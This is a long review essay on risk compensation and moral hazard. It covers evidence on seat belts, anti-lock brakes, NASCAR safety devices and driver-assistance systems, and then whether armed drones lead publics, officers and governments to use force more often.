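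The abstract of the 1975 article calls the offsets "virtually complete", but it contains two qualifications that later accounts tend to leave out. First, the offsets include the safety that car buyers would have demanded without any law. If many buyers would have chosen belts anyway, the rules achieved less than the engineers expected even if nobody drove faster, so the part cancelled by drivers' behaviour could be well below 100 per cent. Second, the shift of deaths from occupants to pedestrians appeared in the year-by-year national figures but not in the comparisons between places. The Fraser Institute reports this shift without a caveat. Peltzman's monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) describes the evidence only as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

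The projection was the weakest part of the method. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976), an exchange between Joksch and Peltzman, Joksch rebuilt the equations and found them too unstable to predict anything. Some variables looked arbitrary, some overlapped, and important ones were missing. The results for young drivers did not match their actual accidents.

Instability is a serious problem here because small errors in the projected trend add up. The American death rate fell by about 3 per cent a year on average between 1920 and 2010, according to *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026). A projection that gets this trend wrong by two percentage points a year will be off by about 15 per cent after seven years, which is nearly the whole effect that Peltzman was looking for.

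Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected both Peltzman's theory and his statistics, citing data Peltzman had not considered, which showed that the vehicle standards reduced deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also used time series and found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering gains appeared to far outweigh it.

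Peltzman now calls his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He also says that his critics accept the theory and argue only about the size of the response, but at least one critic, Robertson, did not accept the theory.

### Seat-belt laws

Crash tests suggest that belts cut the risk of death by 45 per cent, but they cannot show whether Peltzman was right, because nobody in a crash test decides how fast to drive. Police accident reports come from real roads, but they leave out every trip that ended safely. Suppose that 1,000 crashes kill 100 people when nobody wears a belt, and that belts halve the chance of dying in a crash. If belted drivers then have 1,500 crashes, 75 people die. The police reports would show that deaths per crash had halved, but total deaths would have fallen by only a quarter, because the extra crashes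 offset 50 per cent of the benefit. Maheshri and Winston argue that most road-safety research has this defect and that only data covering everyone on the road, such as state totals, can avoid it.

Belt laws offer such a test because American states adopted them at different times, starting with New York in December 1984. By 1997 only New Hampshire had none. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, followed the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Their figures for how many people actually wore belts came mostly from observers posted at intersections. They counted deaths inside cars separately from deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A belt cannot protect a pedestrian, so if belts make drivers careless, deaths outside cars should rise as more drivers wear them.

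Cohen and Einav found that when seat belt laws raised belt use, deaths inside cars fell and deaths outside cars did not change significantly. Earlier researchers had seen more deaths outside cars in places with more belt use, and had taken that as support for Peltzman. But those places also had more deaths inside cars, which by the same reasoning would mean that belts kill the people who wear them. More likely, people buckle up more where the roads are dangerous. Cohen and Einav therefore used only the changes in belt use that the laws produced. Laws that let police stop a driver just for being unbelted raised use by about 22 percentage points, and laws that let police fine only drivers they had already stopped for something else raised it by about 11. A 1 per cent rise in belt use cut deaths inside cars by about 0.13 per cent.

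The second result is imprecise. For a 10 per cent rise in belt use, it is compatible with anything from a 2.8 per cent fall in deaths outside cars to a 2 per cent rise. About 35,000 people a year were dying inside cars and 5,000 outside them, so even a 2 per cent rise would have meant roughly 100 extra deaths among pedestrians and other bystanders, against about 465 fewer deaths inside cars. The extra deaths would have offset only about a fifth of the lives saved inside cars.

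A bigger discrepancy is in the number of lives saved. The government expected that raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 5,536 lives a year, but Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000, which is 46 to 73 per cent fewer. More careless driving could explain some of this gap if it mainly endangered the drivers themselves, for example on empty rural roads. Cohen and Einav found no significant rise in accidents, but they had accident data for only 17 states over six years, and police never hear of many minor crashes. The gap could also arise without any change in driving, because cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law and were already less likely to crash.

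Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws that let police stop drivers for not wearing a seatbelt were associated with 5 to 9 per cent fewer deaths among car occupants. The reduction grew from about 5 per cent in the year such a law took effect to almost 9 per cent four or more years later. If drivers had gradually started taking more risks because they felt protected by their belts, the reduction should have shrunk.

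Anderson and colleagues found no rise in deaths outside cars in their main analysis, but they did in a few alternative versions. When they gave populous states more weight, stricter enforcement of an existing seat belt law was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four versions. Stricter enforcement raised belt use by about 13 percentage points in Cohen and Einav's data, so drivers could have responded by driving more dangerously. But the result depends on how the researchers weighted the states, and stricter enforcement had no clear effect on deaths inside cars, where belts should make the most difference.

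Economics teachers still use seat belts as a stock example of moral hazard. In *Misapplying moral hazard*, a short 2019 essay, Adolph argues that they should stop. Insurance can replace lost money in full, so it can make a person indifferent to losing some, but nothing fully makes up for a severe disability or a death. A sensible driver therefore gains almost nothing by driving worse when that risk falls modestly, especially if the reward is a slightly shorter trip. Adolph also cites a 2007 study by Houston and Richardson, who found that belt laws made everyone on the road safer, including motorcyclists.

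Adolph's conclusion that belts do not encourage risk-taking goes further than Cohen and Einav's evidence, which shows no clear effect but does not rule out a small one. Drivers clearly do respond to some dangers, since most people slow down in snow. The economist Armen Alchian proposed fixing a spear to every steering wheel, pointing at the driver's heart, and predicted much less tailgating. He was surely right, but a spear would make almost any crash fatal, whereas a belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of dying in a crash by 40 to 50 per cent. Drivers could therefore respond to the spear without changing how they drive when belted.

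### Better brakes, airbags and racing cars

Unlike seat belts, anti-lock brakes change how a car handles, because they keep the wheels from locking and let the driver steer while braking hard. In the 1980s, a Munich taxi company fitted them to part of its fleet and kept ordinary brakes on the rest, which were otherwise identical cars. The psychologists Aschenbrenner and Biehl tracked accidents for three years and found that the taxis with anti-lock brakes had no fewer than the others. Instruments in some of the cars recorded very hard braking more often with anti-lock brakes, and observers riding as passengers noted sharper turns and more close calls.

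Few studies of risk compensation come as close to an experiment, and the result rests on recorded behaviour rather than a projection. However, the study covers only one company, whose drivers earned more by finishing trips sooner. The brakes had made hard driving less risky for them, and accidents fell when the company later raised the risk again by making drivers pay part of the repair bill.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) used records of individual drivers to study the effects of airbags and anti-lock brakes on ordinary motorists, allowing for safety-conscious people being more likely to buy them. Neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and they inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for quicker trips. In their later methods paper, Maheshri and Winston say more cautiously that riskier driving "appeared to offset" the technology. Early airbags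 and brakes may also have been less effective than their makers hoped, which would produce the same null result with no change in driving. Unlike the Munich taxi study, which observed driving directly, this study inferred the change in driving only from the missing benefit. The Fraser Institute mentions later studies in which drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely, which supports the same reading.

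Stock-car racing gives the strongest evidence that drivers respond to safer cars. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) studied NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, where researchers can count every accident and know exactly when the cars became safer. They found that drivers raced more recklessly as safety improved. Pope and Tollison (2010) studied the device that holds a driver's head and neck in place during a crash, which NASCAR made compulsory in 2001. According to the passage that the Fraser Institute quotes, the rule almost eliminated serious driver injuries, while the number of accidents per race rose.

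The offset that people often cite from that result is large only when measured in accidents. If the restraint cut serious injuries per accident by 95 per cent, accidents would have to increase twentyfold to return serious injuries to their old level, and the actual increase was far smaller. The extra accidents wrecked more cars and endangered people the device did not protect, but the rule clearly benefited the drivers themselves.

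Racing also differs from commuting in nearly every way that affects how drivers respond to safer equipment. A racing driver gains places and prize money from every fraction of a second, and faces no speed limit or oncoming traffic. Fear of injury is one of the few things holding the driver back, so a device that reduces it has a visible effect. A commuter who drives harder saves only a minute or two, and is discouraged by speed limits, queues, repair bills and insurance premiums, none of which a neck restraint would change. In Trammell's model, most commuters are already close to their ceiling.

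### When drivers respond

James Hedlund, a road-safety researcher, reviewed this literature in 2000 and named four conditions that make compensation likely. The driver must know the safety measure is there (visibility). It must affect the driver, physically or in how safe the driver feels (perceived effect). The driver must have a reason to behave differently (motive) and the freedom to do so (control).

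Most of the devices in the 1960s rules fail the first condition, because drivers don't notice them. Hardly any drivers know whether their steering column absorbs energy, and a dual braking system feels like any other until part of it fails. That makes Peltzman's full offset harder to believe, since few people could have been responding to most of what the rules required. Belts are visible on every trip but give drivers little motive to drive differently. Anti-lock brakes in a taxi meet all four conditions, and so does a neck restraint in a race.

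The conditions are easier to apply after the result is known. Nobody has a scale for measuring motive, so a researcher who finds no compensation can always say the motive was too weak. The conditions are better for predicting which of two devices will produce the larger response than for predicting how large either response will be.

Control, meaning whether people set their own pace, may be the most useful condition for organisations. Science Serving Society, a site that carries the traffic researcher Leonard Evans's work, contrasts ordinary drivers, who set their own pace, with professional drivers on a fixed schedule. Better skills make the professionals safer, as they do airline pilots, because the schedule stops them from using the skill to go faster. Ordinary drivers with better skills may speed up. The Munich taxi drivers were professionals too, but they had no fixed schedule.

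Evans also objects to the term "risk compensation". In the material on Science Serving Society, Evans prefers "human behavior feedback", because people's responses to safety changes vary more widely than the usual terms allow, and those terms imply a mechanism that nobody has shown. The broader term also covers responses that add to a safety gain, and belt use may be an example. In one of Cohen and Einav's calculations, before they isolated the effect of the laws, higher belt use was associated with fewer deaths among people outside cars. This would fit the idea that buckling up reminds drivers of danger, but the association disappeared in their preferred version.

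### Cars that do some of the driving

Newer cars can also help prevent crashes and do some of the driving. *Safety Impacts of Active Safety and Driving Automation Features* (2025) distinguishes active safety features, which watch the road and step in briefly to prevent a crash, from driving automation, which takes over some or all of the driving. Automatic emergency braking is an active safety feature. Partial automation includes systems that steer within a lane and keep a set distance from the car ahead while the driver supervises. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles*, a person using driver assistance has much the same responsibilities as in a car without it, but drivers do not always behave that way.

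Hedlund's conditions suggest that drivers should adapt less to emergency braking than to partial automation. Emergency braking does nothing on most trips, so drivers have little to adapt to. Partial automation works for hours at a time, and drivers have a strong motive to stop watching the road because they can then read messages or eat lunch.

The evidence on attention fits that prediction, though the samples are small. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published two studies of volunteers who drove partly automated cars for about a month. The 29 drivers of a Volvo were more likely to do other things when the system was on. The 14 drivers of a Tesla, which issues alerts when it detects inattention, learned to keep the alerts from escalating while doing other things, so the alerts only partly limited their inattention.

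*AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) estimates that driver assistance as a whole cuts the risk of any accident by 11 to 14 per cent and the risk of a fatal single-vehicle accident by about a third. The paper compares accidents in real traffic across versions of the same car model with different equipment, so its estimates already include the effect of any loss of attention. They don't show how large that effect was, because measuring it would require knowing how much the systems would have reduced accidents if drivers had not changed their behaviour.

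The estimate also changed considerably between versions. An earlier draft by Maheshri and colleagues reported that the same technologies cut all accidents by more than 50 per cent and fatal ones by nearly two-thirds. Maheshri and Winston warn legislators against requiring such features on the basis of inflated estimates, and the change shows how easily such estimates can arise.

Insurance data on braking and warning systems support the same conclusion. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes a study of Mazdas from the 2015 to 2023 model years that compared six bundles of features and four separate systems. Crash reductions grew as manufacturers added and improved features. Insurers have records of cars that never crash as well as those that do, so the data would show extra crashes if drivers had become careless. However, people who pay for the better-equipped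 version may be more careful to begin with.

Partial automation has a weaker record. When IIHS and its sister organisation examined Nissan and BMW models in 2024, they found little sign that it prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by emergency braking and lane warnings. Drivers may have offset the gain by paying less attention, or automated steering within a lane may add little safety on motorways, where crashes are already rare. The attention studies make the first explanation plausible, but neither they nor the crash results can separate the two. The first explanation can't apply to cars with no driver.

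National death rates are weak evidence on whether safer cars led to more dangerous driving. American road deaths fell by 6.7 per cent in 2025, to an estimated 36,640, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). The rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles was the second lowest on record, down from 1.73 in 1994 and 1.17 in 2017. LibreTexts argues that cars have become so much safer that the rate should have fallen much further, and takes the shortfall as a sign that drivers traded safety for speed. But it also suggests that phones may have distracted drivers, and a national rate cannot separate that effect from the effect of drivers trusting their cars.

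### From drivers to institutions

Adolph's argument depends on the driver being in the car, so it is much weaker for institutions, where the person deciding is seldom the one in danger. The small offsets that researchers find with seat belts are therefore a poor guide to how institutions will behave.

People drive because they have somewhere to go, and a seat belt hardly changes how many trips they make, so drivers who compensate for the added safety mostly do so by taking less care. For an institution, using a harmful action more often may matter more than using it less carefully.

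Hedlund's conditions apply to institutions better than the figures from driving studies do. A defence ministry knows that its drones carry no crew, so the conditions of visibility and perceived effect are usually met. Motive depends on whether the risk to crews had been stopping the ministry from acting. Control depends on whether courts, legislators or written procedures can keep the number of uses from rising, much as a timetable constrains a bus driver. The Munich company shows that billing the person who makes the choice can also provide control.

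Studies of armed drones face the same measurement problems as studies of seat belts. People buckle up more where the roads are dangerous, and governments that expect to fight are more likely to buy armed drones, so simply comparing those who have the technology with those who don't would exaggerate its effect. Cohen and Einav dealt with this by using seat belt laws that took effect at different times in different states. It is harder to find records of strikes that were considered and rejected. A list of air strikes leaves them out, just as police accident reports leave out trips that ended safely.

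## Do people approve force more readily when drones remove the risk to their own side?

Because records of rejected strikes are missing, researchers can use survey experiments instead. They randomly give people different descriptions of the same planned attack, changing only the weapon. If approval is higher for the drone version, the drone is probably the cause. The drawback is that respondents don't have to order a strike.

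### The moral hazard argument

Kaag and Kreps's argument that drones create a moral hazard has three steps:

1. Voters in a democracy dislike losing their own soldiers, so the prospect of casualties keeps leaders out of some wars and pushes them to end others.
2. Drones let a government use force without putting its soldiers at risk.
3. Leaders who have drones will therefore use force more often, including when peaceful means might have worked.

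*The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2015), a study for the US Army War College, describes the argument that drones make people more willing to approve force, then tests it. Kaag and Kreps think that drones let a president look strong on defence without being held responsible for soldiers' deaths, and that politicians who refuse to use them may lose office. They fear that leaders will eventually stop needing the public's permission to fight. P. W. Singer, a writer on military technology, made a similar case in *Wired for War* (2009). He wrote that the United States had no draft and no war taxes and had not formally declared war since 1941, and that once mostly machines were at risk, "the already lowering bars to war may well hit the ground".

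Singer later gave a legal example involving the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which limits how long an American president can keep forces in hostilities without the approval of Congress. When critics asked why continuing air strikes abroad did not breach it, the Obama administration answered that the strikes involved no US ground troops, no US casualties and no serious threat of them. On that reading, removing the risk to Americans also removed the Resolution's limit on the president.

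Casualty aversion, the public's reluctance to support military action likely to kill its own soldiers, may have hastened the American withdrawals from Vietnam and Somalia. But the political scientists Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler found that Americans will tolerate losses if they expect to win. Charles Hyde, writing for the Naval War College in 2000, called casualty aversion a myth, yet found strong evidence that senior officers and policymakers believe in it. That belief may be enough for drones to make the use of force more likely, since leaders who expect a backlash over casualties will hold back even if the public would have accepted them.

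How much risk a drone removes depends on what it replaces. Frank Sauer and Niklas Schörnig point out that democracies already limit their losses by using special forces, private contractors and guided missiles. A drone is no safer for its own side than a cruise missile. It is much safer than a piloted aircraft if the enemy can shoot at aircraft, as in Iran, where an F-15E was lost, but only a little safer otherwise.

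Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun suggest that drones could make major wars less likely and small strikes more likely. David Dunn argues that drones have made it easier, politically and technically, to kill terrorism suspects than to arrest them. If so, some strikes have replaced arrests, which raises total harm even if the number of operations stays the same.

### What defenders of drones reply

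The philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that a state has a duty not to expose its soldiers to dangers it could avoid. Under this Principle of Unnecessary Risk, a force that has drones but sends pilots instead is doing wrong. Strawser and others add that drone operators never have to shoot in self-defence, so commanders could forbid them to fire whenever a missile might hit civilians.

Strawser's principle is persuasive for a strike that a government has good reason to carry out anyway. It does not address strikes that a government orders only because no pilot is in danger, which are the ones that worry Kaag and Kreps. A government that accepts the principle could still need a rule to limit these added strikes.

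Strawser also objects that if drones are immoral because they lower the cost of war, so is every other military technology. Ord accepts much of that conclusion, even for battlefield medicine, but questions whether the effect lasts. A new weapon lowers the cost of war for the side that deploys it first, but once the other side has it too, the cost may return to its old level or go higher.

Zack Beauchamp and the philosopher Julian Savulescu agree that drones lower the threshold for war, but think this could be good. States seldom want to risk their soldiers to stop a massacre in a country where they have little at stake, so drones might make them more willing to intervene. Without the fear of losing soldiers, they might also fight with more restraint.

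### Twelve stories about an attack in Yemen

In January 2015, Walsh and Schulzke ran an experiment with 3,784 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Each person read one of 12 mock news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen. The stories varied in whether the attack used drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. They also varied in its goal, which was to hit terrorists who had attacked the United States, punish a state that was threatening oil shipments, stop mass killings, or save a government from violent overthrow.

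Readers expected the fewest American casualties from drones and the most from ground troops. Their approval, on a four-point scale, mostly followed the same order. Drones had more support than ground troops for all four goals, and more than piloted aircraft for three of them. But the differences were small, and the average answer was always between "somewhat approve" and "somewhat disapprove". The difference in support between drones and ground troops was about as large as the one between men and women, which is consistent in surveys about war but not huge.

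The exception was the mission to stop mass killings, for which piloted air strikes had more support than drone strikes. Walsh and Schulzke could not explain this. The result counts only partly against Beauchamp and Savulescu's hope, because drones still had more support than ground troops. If a government's only other option is an invasion, using drones might still increase public support for a rescue.

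Readers of the drone stories learned that no American personnel would be at risk. Readers of the air-strike stories learned that the targets probably had no weapons that could hit aircraft, and readers of the ground stories learned nothing about danger. The extra support for drones could therefore come from the weapon itself or from the explicit reassurance, and it is hard to tell which.

Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones could tip public opinion when it is almost evenly divided, but are unlikely to lead to many more wars. Their data support the first claim better than the second, because the experiment measured approval, not how often governments go to war.

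### A direct test for moral hazard

The extra approval could simply be a response to the lower risk, rather than moral hazard. Walsh and Schulzke's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018) tested for moral hazard by asking whether people would back a drone strike even when it wasn't needed. The test built on work by Aaron Hoffman and colleagues, who had shown that support for military action falls when people learn of a workable alternative.

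About 1,150 people read about a plan for American forces to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge from militants. Half read that the alternatives, such as dropping weapons to the Iraqis or flying in more Iraqi troops, were likely to work, and the other half read that they were unlikely to. If removing the risk to their own side makes people careless about force, those who read about a drone should care little whether the alternatives were likely to work.

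Having a good alternative mattered about as much for drones as for the other weapons. It cut the odds of a more favourable answer by an estimated 49 per cent for drones, 37 per cent for piloted aircraft and 55 per cent for ground troops. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones do not create a moral hazard among the public. The results rule out the extreme case, in which people ignore alternatives altogether once the weapon is a drone. But the margins of error are wide enough that people could still be somewhat less sensitive to alternatives when no American is in danger. The alternatives were also all ways of helping one side to fight, so respondents did not compare a drone strike with diplomacy.

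In a separate, representative sample, people thought a drone strike about as likely to succeed as an air strike or a ground attack, so the extra support for drones probably comes from the crew's safety rather than greater confidence in the weapon. Walsh and Schulzke accept that opinion data cannot test every form of moral hazard. For example, it cannot show whether enemies who are unable to reach a country's soldiers will attack its civilians instead.

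### Officers and the public

Members of the public don't plan strikes, so *Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg 2019) surveyed 78 officers at two US Air Force colleges, along with 303 members of the public for comparison. Everyone read that a rival state had started developing chemical weapons and had previously threatened to use them on its neighbours. Depending on the version, the United States planned to destroy the weapons factory with special forces, a piloted bomber or a drone. In every version, the operation had moderate odds of success and a 50 per cent chance that the enemy would attack the American force. The officers imagined they were planners and chose whether to recommend launching the operation.

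Lin-Greenberg then ran a larger experiment in which 1,609 other members of the public rated the plan instead of deciding whether to launch it. This time he also varied the odds of success.

| Who answered, and what they were asked | Ground forces | Piloted bomber | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 officers: would launch, moderate odds | 8 per cent | 31 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 303 members of the public: would launch, moderate odds | 61 per cent | 52 per cent | 57 per cent |
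| 1,609 members of the public: approve, low odds | 16 per cent | 20 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Same 1,609-person experiment: approve, high odds | 53 per cent | 61 per cent | 77 per cent |

The officers' answers are the best evidence for the moral hazard argument in any of these experiments, but they come from very few people. Only 27 officers considered the drone, and the true share willing to launch it could be from about 43 to 80 per cent. Their reasons fit the argument. Nine of the 27 wrote that a drone put American forces at little or no risk, a reason nobody gave for the bomber or the ground raid. Of the 25 who considered the raid, 15 thought it too risky or too unlikely to work. Still, 10 of the 27 would not launch even the drone. Some officers doubted it could destroy the factory, and others feared that a failed strike would provoke the chemical attack it was meant to prevent.

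If these answers were real rates of use, drones would lead to about twice as many strikes as bombers, so total harm would fall only if a drone strike did less than half as much harm as a bomber strike. With so few officers, the ratio of drone to bomber strikes could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.9. Drones would lead to about eight times as many operations as ground raids, and each would have to do about 87 per cent less harm to keep the total from rising. One invented crisis can't give a real elasticity, but these figures are far larger than the small shifts in public approval would suggest.

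Members of the public in the first experiment were about equally willing to launch the mission regardless of the weapon, and the differences between the three groups could have been due to chance. Lin-Greenberg suggests that they may have cared most about stopping chemical weapons, or may not have known how risky each option was. Unlike officers, they also wouldn't have to live with the consequences of a failed mission.

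In the larger experiment, approval was 24 points higher for a drone than for ground forces, whether the odds of success were low or high. Sample size alone is unlikely to explain why the smaller experiment found no such gap, because its 303 participants would probably have been enough to show one that wide. The form of the question is a more likely explanation, since people may judge a government's plan differently from one they are asked to launch themselves.

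The odds of success affected approval more than the weapon did. Better odds raised approval by 37 points for drones and ground forces, and by 41 for piloted aircraft. More people approved of sending ground forces on a mission likely to succeed than of sending a drone on one likely to fail. In the comparison with ground forces, the weapon's effect was about two-thirds as large as that of the odds, so Lin-Greenberg's claim that the odds "dwarfed" it is too strong there.

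The drone also raised approval from 16 to 40 per cent for a mission that would probably fail. This fits Kaag and Kreps's prediction that people will back such missions because they pose so little risk to their own side. But the drone did not turn minority approval into majority approval at either level of odds.

### Which aircraft would practitioners send?

Real planners discuss their options before they choose. In 2017 Lin-Greenberg ran a tabletop wargame with seven teams made up mostly of military personnel. Each team planned a reconnaissance flight along the border of a hostile fictional state, using either a crewed MC-12 Liberty or an unarmed Predator drone with similar sensors.

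Six of the seven teams sent only the drone, and the other proposed sending both. Every team wanted to avoid American casualties. One participant joked, "who do you write a letter to if a drone is shot down?" Two teams also considered the danger to rescuers if a crew were lost. The team that proposed both aircraft had been leaning towards the drone until a Special Forces veteran argued that pilots notice things that a drone's sensors miss. One respected person could change a decision in a real headquarters in the same way.

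The teams saw drawbacks to using the drone. Four thought the enemy would be more likely to shoot at it than at a crewed aircraft, and three looked for ways to protect it. Lin-Greenberg (2018) argues in *Wargame of Drones* that drones make the use of force more frequent but help stop crises from escalating.

In the reconnaissance game, the teams had to send either a drone or a crewed aircraft, so each drone flight replaced a crewed flight that would have happened anyway. The game is good evidence that planners prefer drones for missions they have already decided to carry out, but it cannot show whether drones would lead them to add missions or use force more often.

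### Italy, Poland and Germany

Most of this research is American, and the United States has lost many more soldiers since 1945 than most European countries. Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, adapted the Yemen story for 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany between May and October 2022. In their version, al Qaeda had tried to bomb an airliner from the reader's country, and the government planned to strike the group's bases.

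One group read that paratroopers would attack, and a second read that drones would. A third read about drones and also learned that none of their country's soldiers would be at risk. This separates the effect of the weapon from the effect of the reassurance, which Walsh and Schulzke had combined. Average support for the attack, on a seven-point scale, was 3.77 for paratroopers, 4.00 for drones and 4.06 for drones with the reassurance.

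Using drones raised approval by 0.11 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) in the European samples. In Lin-Greenberg's larger experiment, the gap between drones and ground forces was roughly 0.6. The scenarios differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the European effect is clearly small. Most of it came from Poland, which had a war on its border. In Germany and in one of the two Italian samples, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

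Telling people that a drone attack would put none of their own soldiers at risk lowered their estimate of the danger but did not significantly raise their support. On a seven-point scale of how likely the attack was to kill their own soldiers, the average rating was 5.07 for paratroopers, 3.99 for drones, and 3.46 for drones with that reassurance. If fear for their own soldiers were the main thing holding these people back, the reassurance should have raised support.

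Alparone and colleagues suggest that casualty aversion may be mainly an American phenomenon, shaped by Vietnam and the wars since. They also consider that it may stop mattering once the risk is low enough, or that people wanted al Qaeda stopped whatever the losses. The last possibility matters for many of these studies because, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, experiments on weapons that can act without a human operator often use terrorists as the enemy, which may inflate approval. In the 2015 Yemen experiment, Walsh and Schulzke also found the most support for attacks on terrorists, whichever weapon the story described.

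Information about the people under attack changed support more than using drones instead of paratroopers did. Alparone and colleagues told some readers of the reassuring drone story that such strikes had often killed civilians, which lowered support by 0.27 standard deviations. They told others that the targets might not be confirmed terrorists, which lowered it by 0.23. A drone strike described with its civilian deaths was therefore less popular than a paratrooper raid described without any, though this comparison is unfair to drones because paratroopers kill civilians too.

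Drones may even make civilian deaths more politically damaging for a government at home. In another experiment, Walsh and Schulzke led some people to expect few civilian deaths from a strike and others to expect more. The strike killed the same number of civilians in every version, but people who had expected few deaths felt more regret and less satisfaction. A government that promises precision therefore takes on a new political risk as it reduces the risk to its own troops, though the new risk restrains it only if the public learns about the civilian deaths.

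### From approval to a decision

Public approval affects a decision only if leaders pay attention to it. Walsh and Schulzke point out that a small rise in approval may not matter to politicians who are determined to fight, or whom voters will judge mostly on other issues. The political scientist Adam Berinsky argues that people take their views on war largely from the politicians they support. If so, a president who wants a strike can create much of the approval for it, and using a drone would add little to that approval.

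The officers' answers are closer to a real decision, but senior commanders and elected leaders decide whether to start a conflict. Planners matter because they supply the options. If they seldom recommend a raid but often recommend a drone strike, commanders and leaders will receive more proposals for strikes, and voters may never hear about the rejected ones.

In all the experiments on approval, the government had already drawn up a plan, and people could only say what they thought of it. Drones might have a larger effect earlier, when officials decide whether a problem calls for a military plan.

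## Have governments with armed drones used force more often?

Officials seldom leave a public record of the strikes they reject, but researchers can count the ones they approve. The longest record covers American strikes on al-Qaeda, Islamic State and their allies in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Strikes rose steeply in all three countries after drones arrived. The strikes in Pakistan later stopped, although the United States still had the drones.

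### Strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia

The US government has never published a full list of strikes, so the figures come mostly from groups that collect press reports and military statements. The table leaves out attacks on the Houthis, the movement that controls much of northern Yemen, because the United States fought them as a separate enemy.

| President | Pakistan | Yemen | Somalia |
|---|---|---|---|
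| George W. Bush | 48 | 1 | 11 |
| Barack Obama | 353 | 255 | 48 |
| Donald Trump, first term | 13 | up to 231 | 219 |
| Joe Biden | None documented | At least 10 reported | 51 |
| Donald Trump, second term | None documented by June 2025 | 16 reported in the first year | At least 207 by July 2026 |

The Pakistan totals come from *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025), published by the Washington think tank New America. New America also compiled the Somalia totals up to Biden. Those for Bush appear in The Nation (2026), and the others appear in New America's *So This Is What ‘America First’ Looks Like*. The latest Somalia figure is from Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026).

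The Daily Beast's *Trump Escalated Obama's War in Yemen* gives the monitoring group Airwars's totals for Yemen under Obama and in Trump's first term, which include some ground raids. Just Security's *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?* dates the first strike there to November 2002. It notes that the government has confirmed no strikes against al-Qaeda in Yemen since 2020, but describes two reported strikes in early 2023. *Trump Continues Yemen Drone War With Virtually No Media Attention* reports the Yemen Data Project's figures of eight for Biden's last year and 16 for the next.

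The annual figures show how quickly each campaign rose and fell.

| Year | Pakistan | Yemen | Somalia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 54 | 2 | 1 |
| 2010 | 122 | 1 | 0 |
| 2011 | 72 | 12 | 4 |
| 2012 | 48 | 56 | 2 |
| 2013 | 26 | 25 | 2 |
| 2014 | 22 | 17 | 3 |
| 2015 | 10 | 24 | 5 |
| 2016 | 3 | 38 | 14 |
| 2017 | 12, including early 2018 | At least 120 | 34 |

Most of the figures for 2009 to 2015 are New America's, as reported in Just Security's *New American Foundation (NAF) Data* (2016). Those for 2016 are from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Obama’s covert drone war in numbers* (2017). The 2010 Pakistan figure and the 2017 row are from New America's *The Drones in Pakistan Are Silent* (2018), which cites US Central Command for Yemen.

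The best record for later years is from Somalia. New America's *The Three Kinds of Declared U.S. Strikes in Somalia in 2023* examined 19 strikes from that year. US Africa Command told Army Times (2026) that it had carried out 10 strikes in 2024, 124 in 2025 and 49 by the start of April 2026. The Long War Journal had counted at least 74 for 2026 by July.

Strike counts often disagree. For Pakistan in 2010, Just Security's copy of the New America data has 100 strikes, New America later gave 122, and the Bureau has 128. For Yemen in 2017, New America found reports of only 48 operations, compared with the military's count of 120 or more. The Bureau confirmed 158 to 178 strikes in Yemen under Obama, while Airwars counted 255. Differences this large make small year-to-year changes meaningless, but they do not undermine the main pattern.

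### Why did the strikes in Pakistan stop?

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 563 strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen under Obama and 57 under Bush. This tenfold rise fits the moral hazard argument, since armed drones were becoming plentiful. But strikes in Pakistan then fell from 122 in 2010 to three in 2016, although drones had not become more expensive or more dangerous to use. Nobody has documented a strike there since 2018.

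New America attributes the fall in strikes to there being fewer reasons to strike. The United States had about 100,000 soldiers in Afghanistan in 2010 and about 15,000 in 2018, so it had fewer troops to protect from militants based across the border in Pakistan. A Pakistani army offensive killed many militants and drove others into Afghanistan, and surviving members of al-Qaeda moved to Syria. Diplomacy also reduced strikes, which paused for six months from the end of 2013 while Pakistan tried to negotiate peace.

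Trump's first term helps separate these reasons from the president's own preferences. In Yemen and Somalia, where al-Qaeda's affiliates were strong, Trump ordered far more strikes per year than Obama had, but in Pakistan the number stayed low. The president and the aircraft were the same in all three places, so the difference must come mostly from the targets and the local wars.

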